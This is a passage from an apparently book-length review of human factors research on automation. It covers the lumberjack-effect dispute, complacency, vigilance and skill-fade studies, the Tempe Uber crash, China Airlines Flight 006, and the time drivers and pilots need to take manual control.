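They were right to reject another of Endsley's criticisms, that the finding was questionable because the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped. When the same crews work in every condition, those intervals include stable differences between crews, which the comparison between conditions removes. The intervals can therefore overlap even when the difference between conditions is reliable. They also noted that the meta-analysis had itself included indirect measures of situation awareness.

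In contrast to the questionnaire results, the operators reported worse cooperation with the automation and more out-of-the-loop problems as the degree of automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these ratings too readily. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, agreed, because experts manage their own workload and often know when they are near their limit. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that the ratings might reflect unfamiliar equipment, dislike of automation or a wish to please the experimenters. Any of these explanations is possible, but operators' ratings still deserve some weight when an experiment is too small to detect a moderate loss of performance.

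### What eight crews can show

The remaining objection concerned statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect of a given size. Power depends on the number of crews, the size of the effect and how much results vary.

A simple version of the comparison uses only the manual condition and the most automated one. The test statistic is the average difference between each crew's two response times, divided by the standard error of that average, which is the standard deviation of the eight differences divided by √8. With eight crews, the statistic must be above about 2.36 or below about −2.36 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

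Suppose the true average difference is 0.46 of a standard deviation, the size of the delay that Griffiths and colleagues found among student air traffic controllers. That figure applies directly if a crew's times in the two conditions correlate at .5. The expected t value is then 0.46 × √8, or 1.30, well short of the 2.36 needed for significance, so the test would probably miss the effect.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Chance that eight crews would reveal it | Crews needed for an 80 per cent chance |
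|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | about 200 |
| 0.46 | 20% | about 40 |
| 0.8 | 49% | 15 |
| 1.0 | 68% | 10 |

These figures somewhat understate the experiment's chance of detecting the effect. A test for a steady trend across all four conditions would raise the 20 per cent to about 26 per cent. If crews were very consistent, with a correlation of .8 between conditions, the chance in the simple comparison would rise to about 43 per cent, so the experiment would still miss an effect of this size more often than it found one.

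Even if the eight crews had shown no average difference, the 95 per cent confidence interval would have run from −0.84 to +0.84 standard deviations. A very large effect would then be unlikely, but there could easily be a moderate one.

Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that their statistical power might have been low for response time and task performance. They added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no effect of automation on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the power of this larger analysis at .94.

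This is their best answer, and Endsley's criticism did not address it. But a power of .94 is the chance of detecting an effect of some assumed size, and the smaller that size, the more informative the null result. If the added measurements came from the same crews, they would make each crew's average more precise but would be less informative about how other crews would behave. The p-values at least show no sign of a strong trend hidden by a small sample.

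Loft proposed replacing these tests with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and so can provide evidence that there is no effect. He treats a factor above 3 as weak evidence and one above 10 as strong. Jamieson and Skraaning were wary because the result depends on what the researcher assumes beforehand about the likely size of the effect.

To illustrate their worry, suppose again that eight crews show an average difference of exactly zero, and treat the variation between crews as known. The factor in favour of no effect over an effect of size *d* is then e raised to the power 8*d*²/2. For a moderate effect (*d* = 0.46), the factor is about 2.3, which falls short of even weak evidence for no effect. For a large effect (*d* = 0.8), it is about 13, which is strong evidence.

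### Surprise and competing work

Endsley thought the crews would have stopped being surprised after their first stuck valve, since every scenario contained one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had not simply learned the solution. Some never discovered the block valve, and others found it late or were slow to use it again when the disturbance changed. The order of the conditions was also random.

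Both observations can be true, since crews may have expected trouble with a valve and still found it hard to handle. But the experiment was a poor test of recovery from an unexpected failure. Loft makes the same criticism of this experiment and most others on automation, because they present several failures in one session. People often miss the first failure and get better at catching later ones, but in ordinary work an operator may see a particular failure only once in a career. Only a handful of studies have tested the response to a single failure.

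Endsley also suggested that a clear display might have kept the crews informed, and argued that out-of-the-loop problems are less likely when people work through a checklist with no competing tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning said the checklist description was wrong, because their crews had to watch the plant and deal with several accumulating problems at once.

The two sides in these exchanges interpret the lumberjack effect differently. Endsley takes it to mean that more automation makes out-of-the-loop events more likely, while displays, training and competing tasks raise or lower the risk. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a general prediction that should appear in realistic work without special conditions. Under Endsley's interpretation, one null result cannot refute the effect. But unless its supporters state in advance which conditions should remove it, they can explain away any null result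 by pointing to a good display or a forgiving task.

Endsley also classified the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents in Gawron's review and found out-of-the-loop or situation awareness problems in 58 per cent of them. The people involved were mostly trained professionals, so expertise does not make operators immune. However, a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation failed and the crew recovered, and it does not compare crews who had more automation with crews who had less. It therefore supports the claim that experts can lose track of automated systems, but it cannot test the lumberjack effect, which is the claim that experts' recovery gets worse as the degree of automation rises.

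### Sorting automation failures

The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to write *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers had defined the term either too narrowly, as a fault in the support system alone, or so broadly that it covered any human misconception about automation. They reviewed three aviation events and proposed a taxonomy:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
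|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation itself malfunctions or loses a function | A conflict-detection aid misses a pair of aircraft |
| Systemic automation failure | Automation runs as designed on bad data, hides another fault or meets conditions outside its design | A failed sensor feeds false readings to a Boeing 737 MAX |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design does not fit what people can see or understand | The automation enters a hidden mode |
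| Human or organizational slip or misconception | People misunderstand the automation or operate it wrongly | A crew disengages an autopilot by accident |

They did not count the last category among automation-induced failures. They mainly objected that researchers almost always study the first category and then apply the results to accidents in the second.

The journal published fifteen commentaries, and one by Kanaan and Donmez partly corrected the complaint. They sorted 93 failure events from driving studies and found that most belonged in the third category, typically because the automation had entered an unexpected mode. Only two studies used systemic failures, so Skraaning and Jamieson were right that these were rarely studied, but they were wrong about which failures the other studies had used.

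Mumaw (2024) argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that human-factors specialists should concentrate on making the interface show what the automation is trying to do, whether its data are valid and how close it is to a limit. In many accidents, the automation performs as designed but the crew does not know these things. Skraaning and Jamieson called this focus needlessly limiting, since designers first have to know which failures an interface should reveal. The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests, because designers can use a list of failure mechanisms to learn what can go wrong and Mumaw's list to work out what the crew must be able to see when it does.

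Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warned that a label such as "human performance challenges" may lead investigators to blame the operator when an organization had neglected testing or training. She would allow several labels for one event. Skraaning and Jamieson themselves classified Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 as both a systemic failure and an interaction breakdown, which supports her view. They reworded parts of the taxonomy in response. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification.

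Endsley said that nobody had shown that the categories affect how people respond. This is the most important objection for the lumberjack dispute, because if people recover equally badly from every kind of failure, it matters little whether the valve or the procedure system failed.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of failure matters. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke describes an experiment in which three-member teams used a remotely piloted aircraft to take photographs. In some trials a display stopped showing location information, and the team members passed the information to each other instead. In others the fault lay with a teammate who was supposedly autonomous but was secretly played by a person. The teams then kept repeating their requests, or gave up and moved to the next target. Some participants assumed that the mistake was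 their own. The two faults also deprived the teams of different help, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the kind of failure from the effect of the missing help.

Skraaning and Jamieson conceded they had no such evidence for their own categories, but said they had begun using the Halden simulator to test how operators respond to systemic failures. They added that none of the fifteen commentaries had defended the usual laboratory failures as realistic.

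### A test both sides could accept

Wickens and colleagues set fairly clear criteria for a proper test. The automation whose degree varies must itself fail, by dropping out or giving wrong advice. The researchers must measure performance before and after the failure, track what operators know about the plant's current state, and use enough crews to detect an effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning ask supporters to demonstrate the effect with trained operators in a realistic setting or revise the model to specify where it applies. They would also want the failures to resemble those in real plants and aircraft. These demands are compatible. An experiment could satisfy both sides about the kind of failure by including a procedure system that recommends a wrong step because a sensor has failed.

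Recruiting enough operators is the harder problem. An experiment in which every crew works under both degrees of automation needs about 40 crews, or 120 licensed operators, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If each crew can face only one failure, so that it comes as a surprise, researchers must compare separate groups and would need about 75 crews in each, or 450 operators in all. Laboratories could pool smaller experiments if they agreed on scenarios and measures beforehand.

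The two sides would also have to agree on the smallest effect worth finding. A delay of 0.46 standard deviations might be a few seconds in one plant and a minute in another, and whether it matters depends on how much time operators have to close the valve.

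## What do operators lose while the automation is working?

While the automation is working, operators can lose track of the current situation, sometimes within minutes, and can lose practised skill over months or years. A clear display might restore their awareness in seconds, but they need practice to rebuild a skill.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment too short for skill to fade. Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on a screen: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, watching four meters for abnormal readings, and pumping fuel between tanks to hold two of them at the right level. For most participants, a computer took over one job for ten minutes and then returned it to them, four times in all.

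People did not do a task significantly worse after taking it back from the computer. With only six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest loss, and an average over ten minutes would hide a few clumsy seconds at the start. But people don't forget how to steer a cursor in ten minutes, and the screen showed them everything they needed to resume. They were less good at supervising the computer. The researchers had planted small faults in its work, and people later reported 50 per cent of those in tracking, 40 per cent in meter-watching and only 25 per cent in fuel management.

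### Complacency and divided attention

Researchers describe poor monitoring in terms of vigilance and complacency. Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare signals, and it tends to decline as a watch goes on. Complacency is an unjustified assumption that all is well, which leads the operator to check less.

A second experiment in the 1992 report tested complacency. Another 24 adults did the tracking and fuel jobs by hand while the computer monitored the meters. Each ten-minute block had sixteen malfunctions. When the computer detected one, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the meter and press a key.

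For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of every 16 malfunctions for half the group and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. By the fifth block, people in the second group were detecting more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions that the computer missed. The constant-reliability group did worse from the second block onwards. For the last twenty minutes the computer detected no malfunctions, and the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the second group.

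Surprisingly, the half of the constant group whose computer missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did about as badly as the half whose computer missed 2. If people had relaxed because the computer was good, the first half should have watched more closely. The researchers suggested that people form an early opinion of how a device behaves and have little reason to revise it while the device stays the same.

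Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, people were again much worse at detecting failures when the computer's reliability was constant. But when they had only the meters to watch, they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the computer was, so the loss depended on having other work to do.

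"Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for neglecting the meters. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers told people to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the computer would handle the meters, but also to catch whatever it missed. Someone who neglected the meters was partly following instructions.

Poor monitoring can go unnoticed for a long time because the machine makes up for it. Suppose a computer catches 14 of every 16 faults and the operator catches half of the rest. Together they miss one fault in 16. If the computer then fails and the operator still catches only half of the faults, the operator misses eight of every 16.

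*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

These participants also had several failures to detect every ten minutes, whereas some operators supervise systems that fail once in ten million hours. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment by Manly and colleagues in which people detected a smaller share of signals when signals were rarer. They also report that Mosier and colleagues examined NASA incident reports that suggested over-reliance on automation and found a probable vigilance failure in 77 per cent of them. Because those reports all involved suspected over-reliance, the figure does not show how common vigilance failures are in ordinary flying.

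### Waiting and getting tired

An operator may miss a change because nothing has happened for a while, or because the shift has been long. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to tell these two causes apart by tracking eye movements. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes. Whenever the autopilot made a large change to altitude, speed, heading or flaps, the volunteers had to judge whether it went in the same direction as the previous change. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, and the researchers assumed people would disengage more during long waits.

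People responded more slowly after long waits, though no less accurately. The effect was small: a difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest waits, assuming that all times in the statistical model are in seconds.

Before a change that followed a long wait, people moved their eyes less often and looked at each spot for longer. But as the session went on, they looked at each spot for less time, and they blinked more often and for longer. Their eyelids also drooped slightly, although that result became uncertain when the model allowed the amount of change to vary from person to person.

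This is decent evidence that disengagement and falling vigilance are different states, but weaker evidence that both do harm. Responses did not slow down over the 90 minutes, so people's eyes looked sleepier without any measurable loss of performance. The analysis also left out changes that people did not respond to, which the researchers put at about 10 per cent of the total. (Twelve people with 152 responses each would make 1,824, and the analysis covers 1,533, so the share may have been nearer 16 per cent.) Someone who has completely stopped paying attention does not respond, so the analysis may have missed the worst moments.

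Eye tracking is also far from being able to warn a supervisor that a pilot's attention has drifted. Ficarella and colleagues trained a program to predict from eye movements whether the next response would be fast or slow. It was right at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, even though the researchers had excluded responses of middling speed.

### Mind wandering

When operators stop paying attention to the instruments, they may turn to another task, or their minds may wander. Mind wandering is thinking about something unrelated to the task, such as dinner plans. According to the studies that Gouraud and colleagues review, people's minds wander between 24 and 60 per cent of the time, and more when a task is easy, long or monotonous.

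In an experiment covered by the review, Casner and Schooler had pilots fly simulated approaches, following a series of beacons at altitudes given by a controller. The researchers interrupted at set times to ask what the pilots were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more when automation was high and they had no interaction with it. They tended to use the free time to think about unrelated things rather than plan ahead, as designers often hope they will. Mind wandering also led them to forget to report their position as instructed.

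Gouraud and colleagues argue that mind wandering could explain part of the out-of-the-loop problem, because it also weakens perception and understanding. People whose minds wander while they read, for example, understand less of the text. Their review describes a possible vicious circle, which Smallwood and colleagues call the cascading model of inattention. A reader who misses a sentence understands the next one less well, so the text becomes less interesting and the reader's mind wanders more. An operator who misses a change on a display could lose track of what the system is doing in the same way.

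For operators this is still a hypothesis, and it isn't clear what starts the process. Complacency might free attention for unrelated thoughts, or mind wandering might come first and make people complacent. In a 2018 paper, the same three researchers reported that mind wandering influenced people's engagement with the task but did not depend on how reliable the automation was. That counts against the simple explanation that people daydream because they trust a reliable machine.

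### Watching instead of choosing

Endsley and Kiris blamed passive processing for what people lost in the 1995 experiment with the failed expert system, and this would affect even an attentive supervisor. Daydreaming can't explain the whole loss, because people had still taken in the basic information.

Someone who has compared several routes before choosing one may later remember why the others were worse. In a related result called the generation effect, people remember a word better if they had to produce it from a clue than if they only read it. The same process may be at work in control rooms, although running one is very different from learning a list of words.

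Experienced air traffic controllers can have trouble too. Gouraud and colleagues describe a study by Endsley and Rodgers in which controllers were poor at detecting conflicts in recorded traffic that they could only watch. In another study they describe, by Willems and Truitt, controllers who monitored passively were slower to answer questions about the traffic and recalled less of it as it grew heavier. A controller who gives up control no longer plans, makes decisions or talks to pilots, so neither study shows exactly which of these activities keeps a person informed.

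People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software, may face the same difficulty when they review finished work that they did not follow as it was being done. This is an analogy, since Endsley and Kiris did not study anyone reviewing software. Reviewers also have an advantage over pilots, because a finished program stays the same while they read and test it, whereas an aircraft keeps moving while the pilot works out what is wrong. But a reviewer with a long queue of work may have no time to reconstruct the agent's reasons.

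### Feedback and the feeling of control

Operators may also lose information because the machine no longer passes it on. Gouraud and colleagues cite interviews in which power plant operators said they generally avoided higher levels of automation because they didn't know what the automation was doing.

Automation can also hide the operator's own mistakes. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), sixty adults, thirty in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The researchers did not tell them that a computer was reducing their errors by a fixed percentage. At 90 per cent assistance, a person who was 100 pixels off target would see an error of 10 pixels. At full automation, the cursor followed the target perfectly however they moved the joystick.

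After each trial, which lasted less than 17 seconds, people rated how much control they felt they had over the cursor. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency. A standard explanation is that people compare the result they expected from an action with what they see, and feel in control when the two match.

| Computer's share of the correction | Feeling of control, compared with no assistance |
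|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference |
| 95% | Lower |
| Full automation | Lower |

An earlier experiment by Berberian and colleagues seems to show the opposite. As Ueda and colleagues describe it, people in a flight simulator had to change heading to avoid another aircraft, and they felt less in control with each step the computer took over. The two results are compatible if feeling in control depends on staying physically involved. Berberian's participants gave up whole steps, such as deciding on the heading, while Ueda's kept moving the joystick throughout.

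Some researchers have suggested that a weaker sense of agency helps cause out-of-the-loop problems, and Ueda and colleagues conclude that leaving operators a small share of continuous control may be enough to preserve that sense. But feeling in control may be a poor guide to whether someone is ready to take over. In the sample plots, the participant's real cursor, which nobody could see, strayed further from the target as assistance increased. If the computer had cut out, all of that error would have appeared at once. Ueda and colleagues did not test a failure, so their experiment cannot show whether people who felt in control would have recovered better.

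### What drivers do with partial automation

The largest body of evidence on what people do while automation works comes from cars. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road throughout. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and to do other things, such as texting. Their mental workload did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

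Results vary a good deal across individual studies. Dunn and colleagues collected data from two groups of drivers for at least a year. The group of 30 looked away from the road more when the automation was on, but the group of 120 did not. Gaspar and Carney found longer single glances at the touchscreen under automation but no difference in the average total time that drivers looked away.

The workload result is particularly hard to interpret. Banks and Stanton found that automation raised workload, and Damböck and colleagues found that it lowered it, so the average may be near zero because real effects in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers also disagree on how to interpret one of the main measures, in which drivers respond to a signal every few seconds. They usually take a slow response as a sign of high workload, because the driver has no attention to spare. But Biondi and colleagues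 took worse responses under automation as a sign of low workload, presumably because a driver with little to do becomes less alert.

The length of the drive and familiarity with automation seem to matter. In a later study by Biondi and colleagues, 71 drivers responded equally fast overall with and without automation, but their responses slowed more with automation over a drive of more than two and a half hours. Naujoks and colleagues found that drivers who had used automation before did more side tasks when it was on. Someone who has used a system for months without trouble may be more willing to pick up a phone than someone trying it for the first time.

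But some drivers use their spare attention well. In a simulator study by He and colleagues, drivers with automation spent longer looking at cues to what was about to happen on the road. Vasta and Biondi also left out studies that looked only at takeovers, so their analysis shows where drivers put their attention, not how well they recover control.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

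The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 350 feet away, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in.

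The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before, so she was looking away for most of the time she had to act. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience with the system.

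People in the 1993 experiments were good at finding failures when they had nothing else to do, but their sessions lasted half an hour and failures were frequent. Supervising the car was the Tempe operator's only job, so those results suggest she should have monitored it well. However, she was on her second lap of a fixed test route, and she took up another activity.

The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash cannot establish that automation caused the distraction, because people also watch their phones while driving by hand. But Vasta and Biondi's results make it plausible, since on average drivers do this more when automation is on.

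Uber's decisions had made her attention more important. The company switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its test system was active. It had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator might have noticed the pedestrian, or at least noticed that she was using her phone.

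### Skill that goes unused

Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the operator had forgotten how to brake. Skill fade is a slower problem, and it can affect someone who is fully alert when the automation fails. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose skill through lack of practice. Ueda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that using a tool with automatic assistance may also overwrite a person's existing skill with the unassisted tool.

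In 2014, Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the amount of automation on both routine and non-routine flights. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

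A pilot who spends twenty minutes hand-flying an approach may therefore be practising the skills that need practice least. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts while using the automation also tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This suggests that following what the automation is doing may keep some thinking skills in use, but the study can't rule out that less able pilots were more inclined to daydream.

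Casner's team tested the pilots once and had no record of how well the pilots had done the same tasks years before. They may have done worse at the thinking tasks than at hand-flying because thinking skills fade faster, or because the thinking tasks were always harder.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors' unassisted colonoscopies before and after the introduction of an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Doctors at four centres in Poland began using the system but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

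That share fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true change could be small. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the two sets of examinations took place at different times with different patients. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex, but not for anything they had not recorded. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the system for several months and then have all of them examine patients without it.

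Even if AI use did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost a habit of careful searching rather than the skill of recognising growths. Three months is a short time to forget that skill after thousands of examinations. They may have become used to waiting for a marker to appear and searched less carefully when there was none. The habit might return after a few weeks of working without the system. To test this explanation, researchers could show the same doctors still images of growths. If the doctors recognised these as well as ever but still missed growths during live examinations, the problem would be in how they searched.

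## What must an operator find out before taking manual control, and how long does it take?

An operator whose skills are fresh can still get the first input wrong, because the right input depends on what is happening at that moment. A pilot taking over from an autopilot may need to turn the control wheel left, turn it right or hold it where it is, and flying skill alone does not settle which. The facts that do are of several kinds:

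| What the operator must find out | Example |
|---|---|
| The state of the vehicle or plant | A tank is 80 per cent full and still filling |
| The automation's mode, and what it was compensating for | An autopilot is holding the wheel to the left to counter a weak engine |
| The goal, and how much of the work is done | A drone looking for a missing walker has searched three of five strips of land |
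| What is pending | A controller has cleared an aircraft to descend, but it has not started down |
| The resources left | The drone has 12 minutes of battery and needs 8 to fly home |
| The constraints outside | Another aircraft is crossing 1,000 feet below |

The operator has to consider these facts together. If a fourth strip takes five minutes to search, twelve minutes of battery is enough only when the flight home takes seven minutes or less.

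Someone who takes over the drone may fly it perfectly and still waste the flight by searching a strip that has already been searched. The drone's position and battery level are probably on the screen, but the list of searched strips may be in a log, and a colleague may be the only person who remembers the plan to go back and check a possible sighting.

For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems. They concluded that as one person takes charge of several vehicles, supervisors will have to follow the goals, tasks and status of whole missions, whereas today's operators mostly follow vehicles and sensors. Existing displays did not meet even the operators' current needs. The interviews recorded what experts expect and did not measure how long an operator takes to work out the state of a mission.

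According to Bainbridge, operators who ran industrial plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour early to get the feel of the process. Besides taking in readings, they made predictions and decisions that they could use later, for example that a tank would overflow in twenty minutes unless someone opened the drain. An operator who has to step in quickly at an automated plant must act on minimal information, and can use wider knowledge of the plant only after having time to check and think.

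The operators chose when to arrive, and many chemical processes change slowly enough that watching them for longer is useful, so half an hour is not a measured minimum. Even so, these skilled operators, who could already read every dial, did not think a glance was enough.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco, when the outer engine on its right wing failed to respond to the automatic throttle. This was the Boeing 747 in Kaber and Endsley's example, though its crew did know that the engine had lost power. The autopilot hid the growing imbalance from them. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to show how.

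The effective way to correct the pull to the right was to use left rudder, but the autopilot could not control the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel, which moves the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, and it could turn the wheel no further than 22.9 degrees.

| Time | Position of the control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
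| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain disconnected the autopilot | 64° right |

After the engine stopped responding at about 10:11:10, the autopilot kept the wings nearly level for more than two and a half minutes, until it had used up all the correction it had. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign of the growing imbalance was the position of the control wheel. The captain did not normally check the wheel when he scanned the instruments, and his hands were not on it. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by countering each change until the trend is beyond control.

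The captain was watching the airspeed, and he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed. Within about four seconds the wheel had returned to the centre, which removed the correction to the left. According to the recorder, the wheel then moved as much as 59 degrees to the right, which was the wrong way. The captain had not used the rudder.

The aircraft rolled through a full circle and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. Both pilots thought their attitude indicators, the instruments that show bank and pitch, had failed. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

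Lowering the nose was a sensible response to falling airspeed, but the captain also needed to know how far the aircraft had banked and how much left wheel the autopilot was holding. The training manual told pilots to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred before they disconnected the autopilot. With the wheel centred, disconnecting the autopilot would not remove a correction the pilot hadn't noticed.

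The autopilot's masking explains only part of the accident. In the last 52 seconds before the pilot disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft banked increasingly to the right, and the attitude indicator showed this next to the airspeed indicator he was watching. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments properly, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

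It also noted that a pilot who switches from monitoring to controlling needs time to work out the aircraft's status before taking corrective action. When the captain took over, the aircraft needed the right correction immediately. If he had disconnected the autopilot three minutes earlier, as his training recommended, he would have had to counter the imbalance by hand and would probably have noticed it.

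### The steps of a takeover

A good recovery on Flight 006 would have included seven steps:

1. **Notice** that the engine has not responded and the airspeed is falling.
2. **Orient** by checking height, speed, bank and heading, and where the autopilot is holding the wheel.
3. **Diagnose** the loss of thrust and the autopilot's correction for it.
4. **Project** the roll to the right when that correction runs out.
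5. **Decide** to apply left rudder and descend.
6. **Act** by trimming the rudder, disconnecting the autopilot and lowering the nose.
7. **Stabilise** the aircraft by making further corrections until the wings stay level and the speed holds.

In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues describe a similar mix of mental and physical stages for drivers, who must first look back at the road and scan the scene.

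Some of these steps can overlap. A driver can grip the wheel while still looking for the hazard. A pilot can keep diagnosing the problem after the first action, and the aircraft's response may help. For example, if a little left rudder allows the control wheel to come back towards the centre, uneven thrust is a likely cause. Other steps have to wait for earlier ones, since a driver cannot safely choose between swerving left and right before checking what is in each lane.

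An out-of-practice operator learns less from the system's response. Bainbridge points out that such an operator may not be able to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the system or from their own misjudged input. The operator then has to correct the effects of the bad input as well as the original fault.

Operators are sometimes right to act before they diagnose the problem. They can "buy time", in Bainbridge's phrase, with manual responses that they have practised until they can do them without thinking. A pilot in an unexplained turn can level the wings, and a driver who runs into thick fog can ease off the accelerator. A good holding action is safe under every likely explanation and leaves other options open. Shutting down an engine meets neither condition. The crew of the Nord 262 at Los Angeles shut down the engine that was still driving the aircraft.

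Even a holding action requires knowing something about the situation. To level the wings, a pilot has to know which way the aircraft is banked, and the crew of Flight 006 could not tell while they were in the clouds. Bainbridge adds that operators need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and that someone must understand the possible failures well enough to be sure the practised responses cover every category of failure. If the response takes more separate actions than a person can make in the time available, the machine has to do some of them.

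The speed of the process determines how useful a holding action can be. If a plant can run on for several minutes without harm, operators have time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. When a failure develops within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge thinks the response must be automatic, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it.

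### A seven-second warning

Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, when it warns the driver about a stationary obstacle seven seconds ahead. The obstacle is 253 metres away. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

36.1² / (2 × 8) ≈ 82 metres

The car can therefore travel another 171 metres, which takes about 4.7 seconds, before the brakes must go on. If braking is the only way to avoid the collision, the time budget is 4.7 seconds, even though the obstacle is seven seconds away.

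The driver has to notice the warning, look up, find the obstacle, recognise that it is not moving, decide to brake and press the pedal within 4.7 seconds. Someone who spends two seconds finishing a text message has 2.7 seconds for the rest. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the total falls to about 2.5 seconds. These figures assume that the brakes reach full force immediately.

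At this speed, a driver who brakes one second too late on the dry road will hit the obstacle at about 87 km/h, because the car travels 36 metres in that second and no longer has enough room to stop.

Swerving around the obstacle might take less distance than stopping. But to swerve safely, the driver would also have to find out whether the next lane was clear and whether a faster car was coming up behind, which would take more time.

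### Measured takeover times in driving

A driver can respond quickly to a takeover request and still drive badly. *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from the British driverless-car project Venturer, describes an experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than they did in manual driving. The review attributes the less effective braking to reduced situation awareness.

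Steady control takes much longer than the first response. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, had people drive on a simulated motorway with automation that steered and controlled the speed, normally at 70 mph. In one drive the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least ten seconds. Each time, the driver had to control the car by hand for about a minute before the automation could resume. (The paper reports 46 participants, missing data from 12 and results for the remaining 37, which does not add up.)

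In both drives, people took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in the lane. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. After about the first ten seconds, their steering was steadier if the automation had switched off on schedule than if it had switched off because they were looking away. Their gaze also settled sooner after a scheduled switch-off. When the automation had switched off because they were looking away, the share of their gaze on the centre of the road fluctuated for about 40 seconds.

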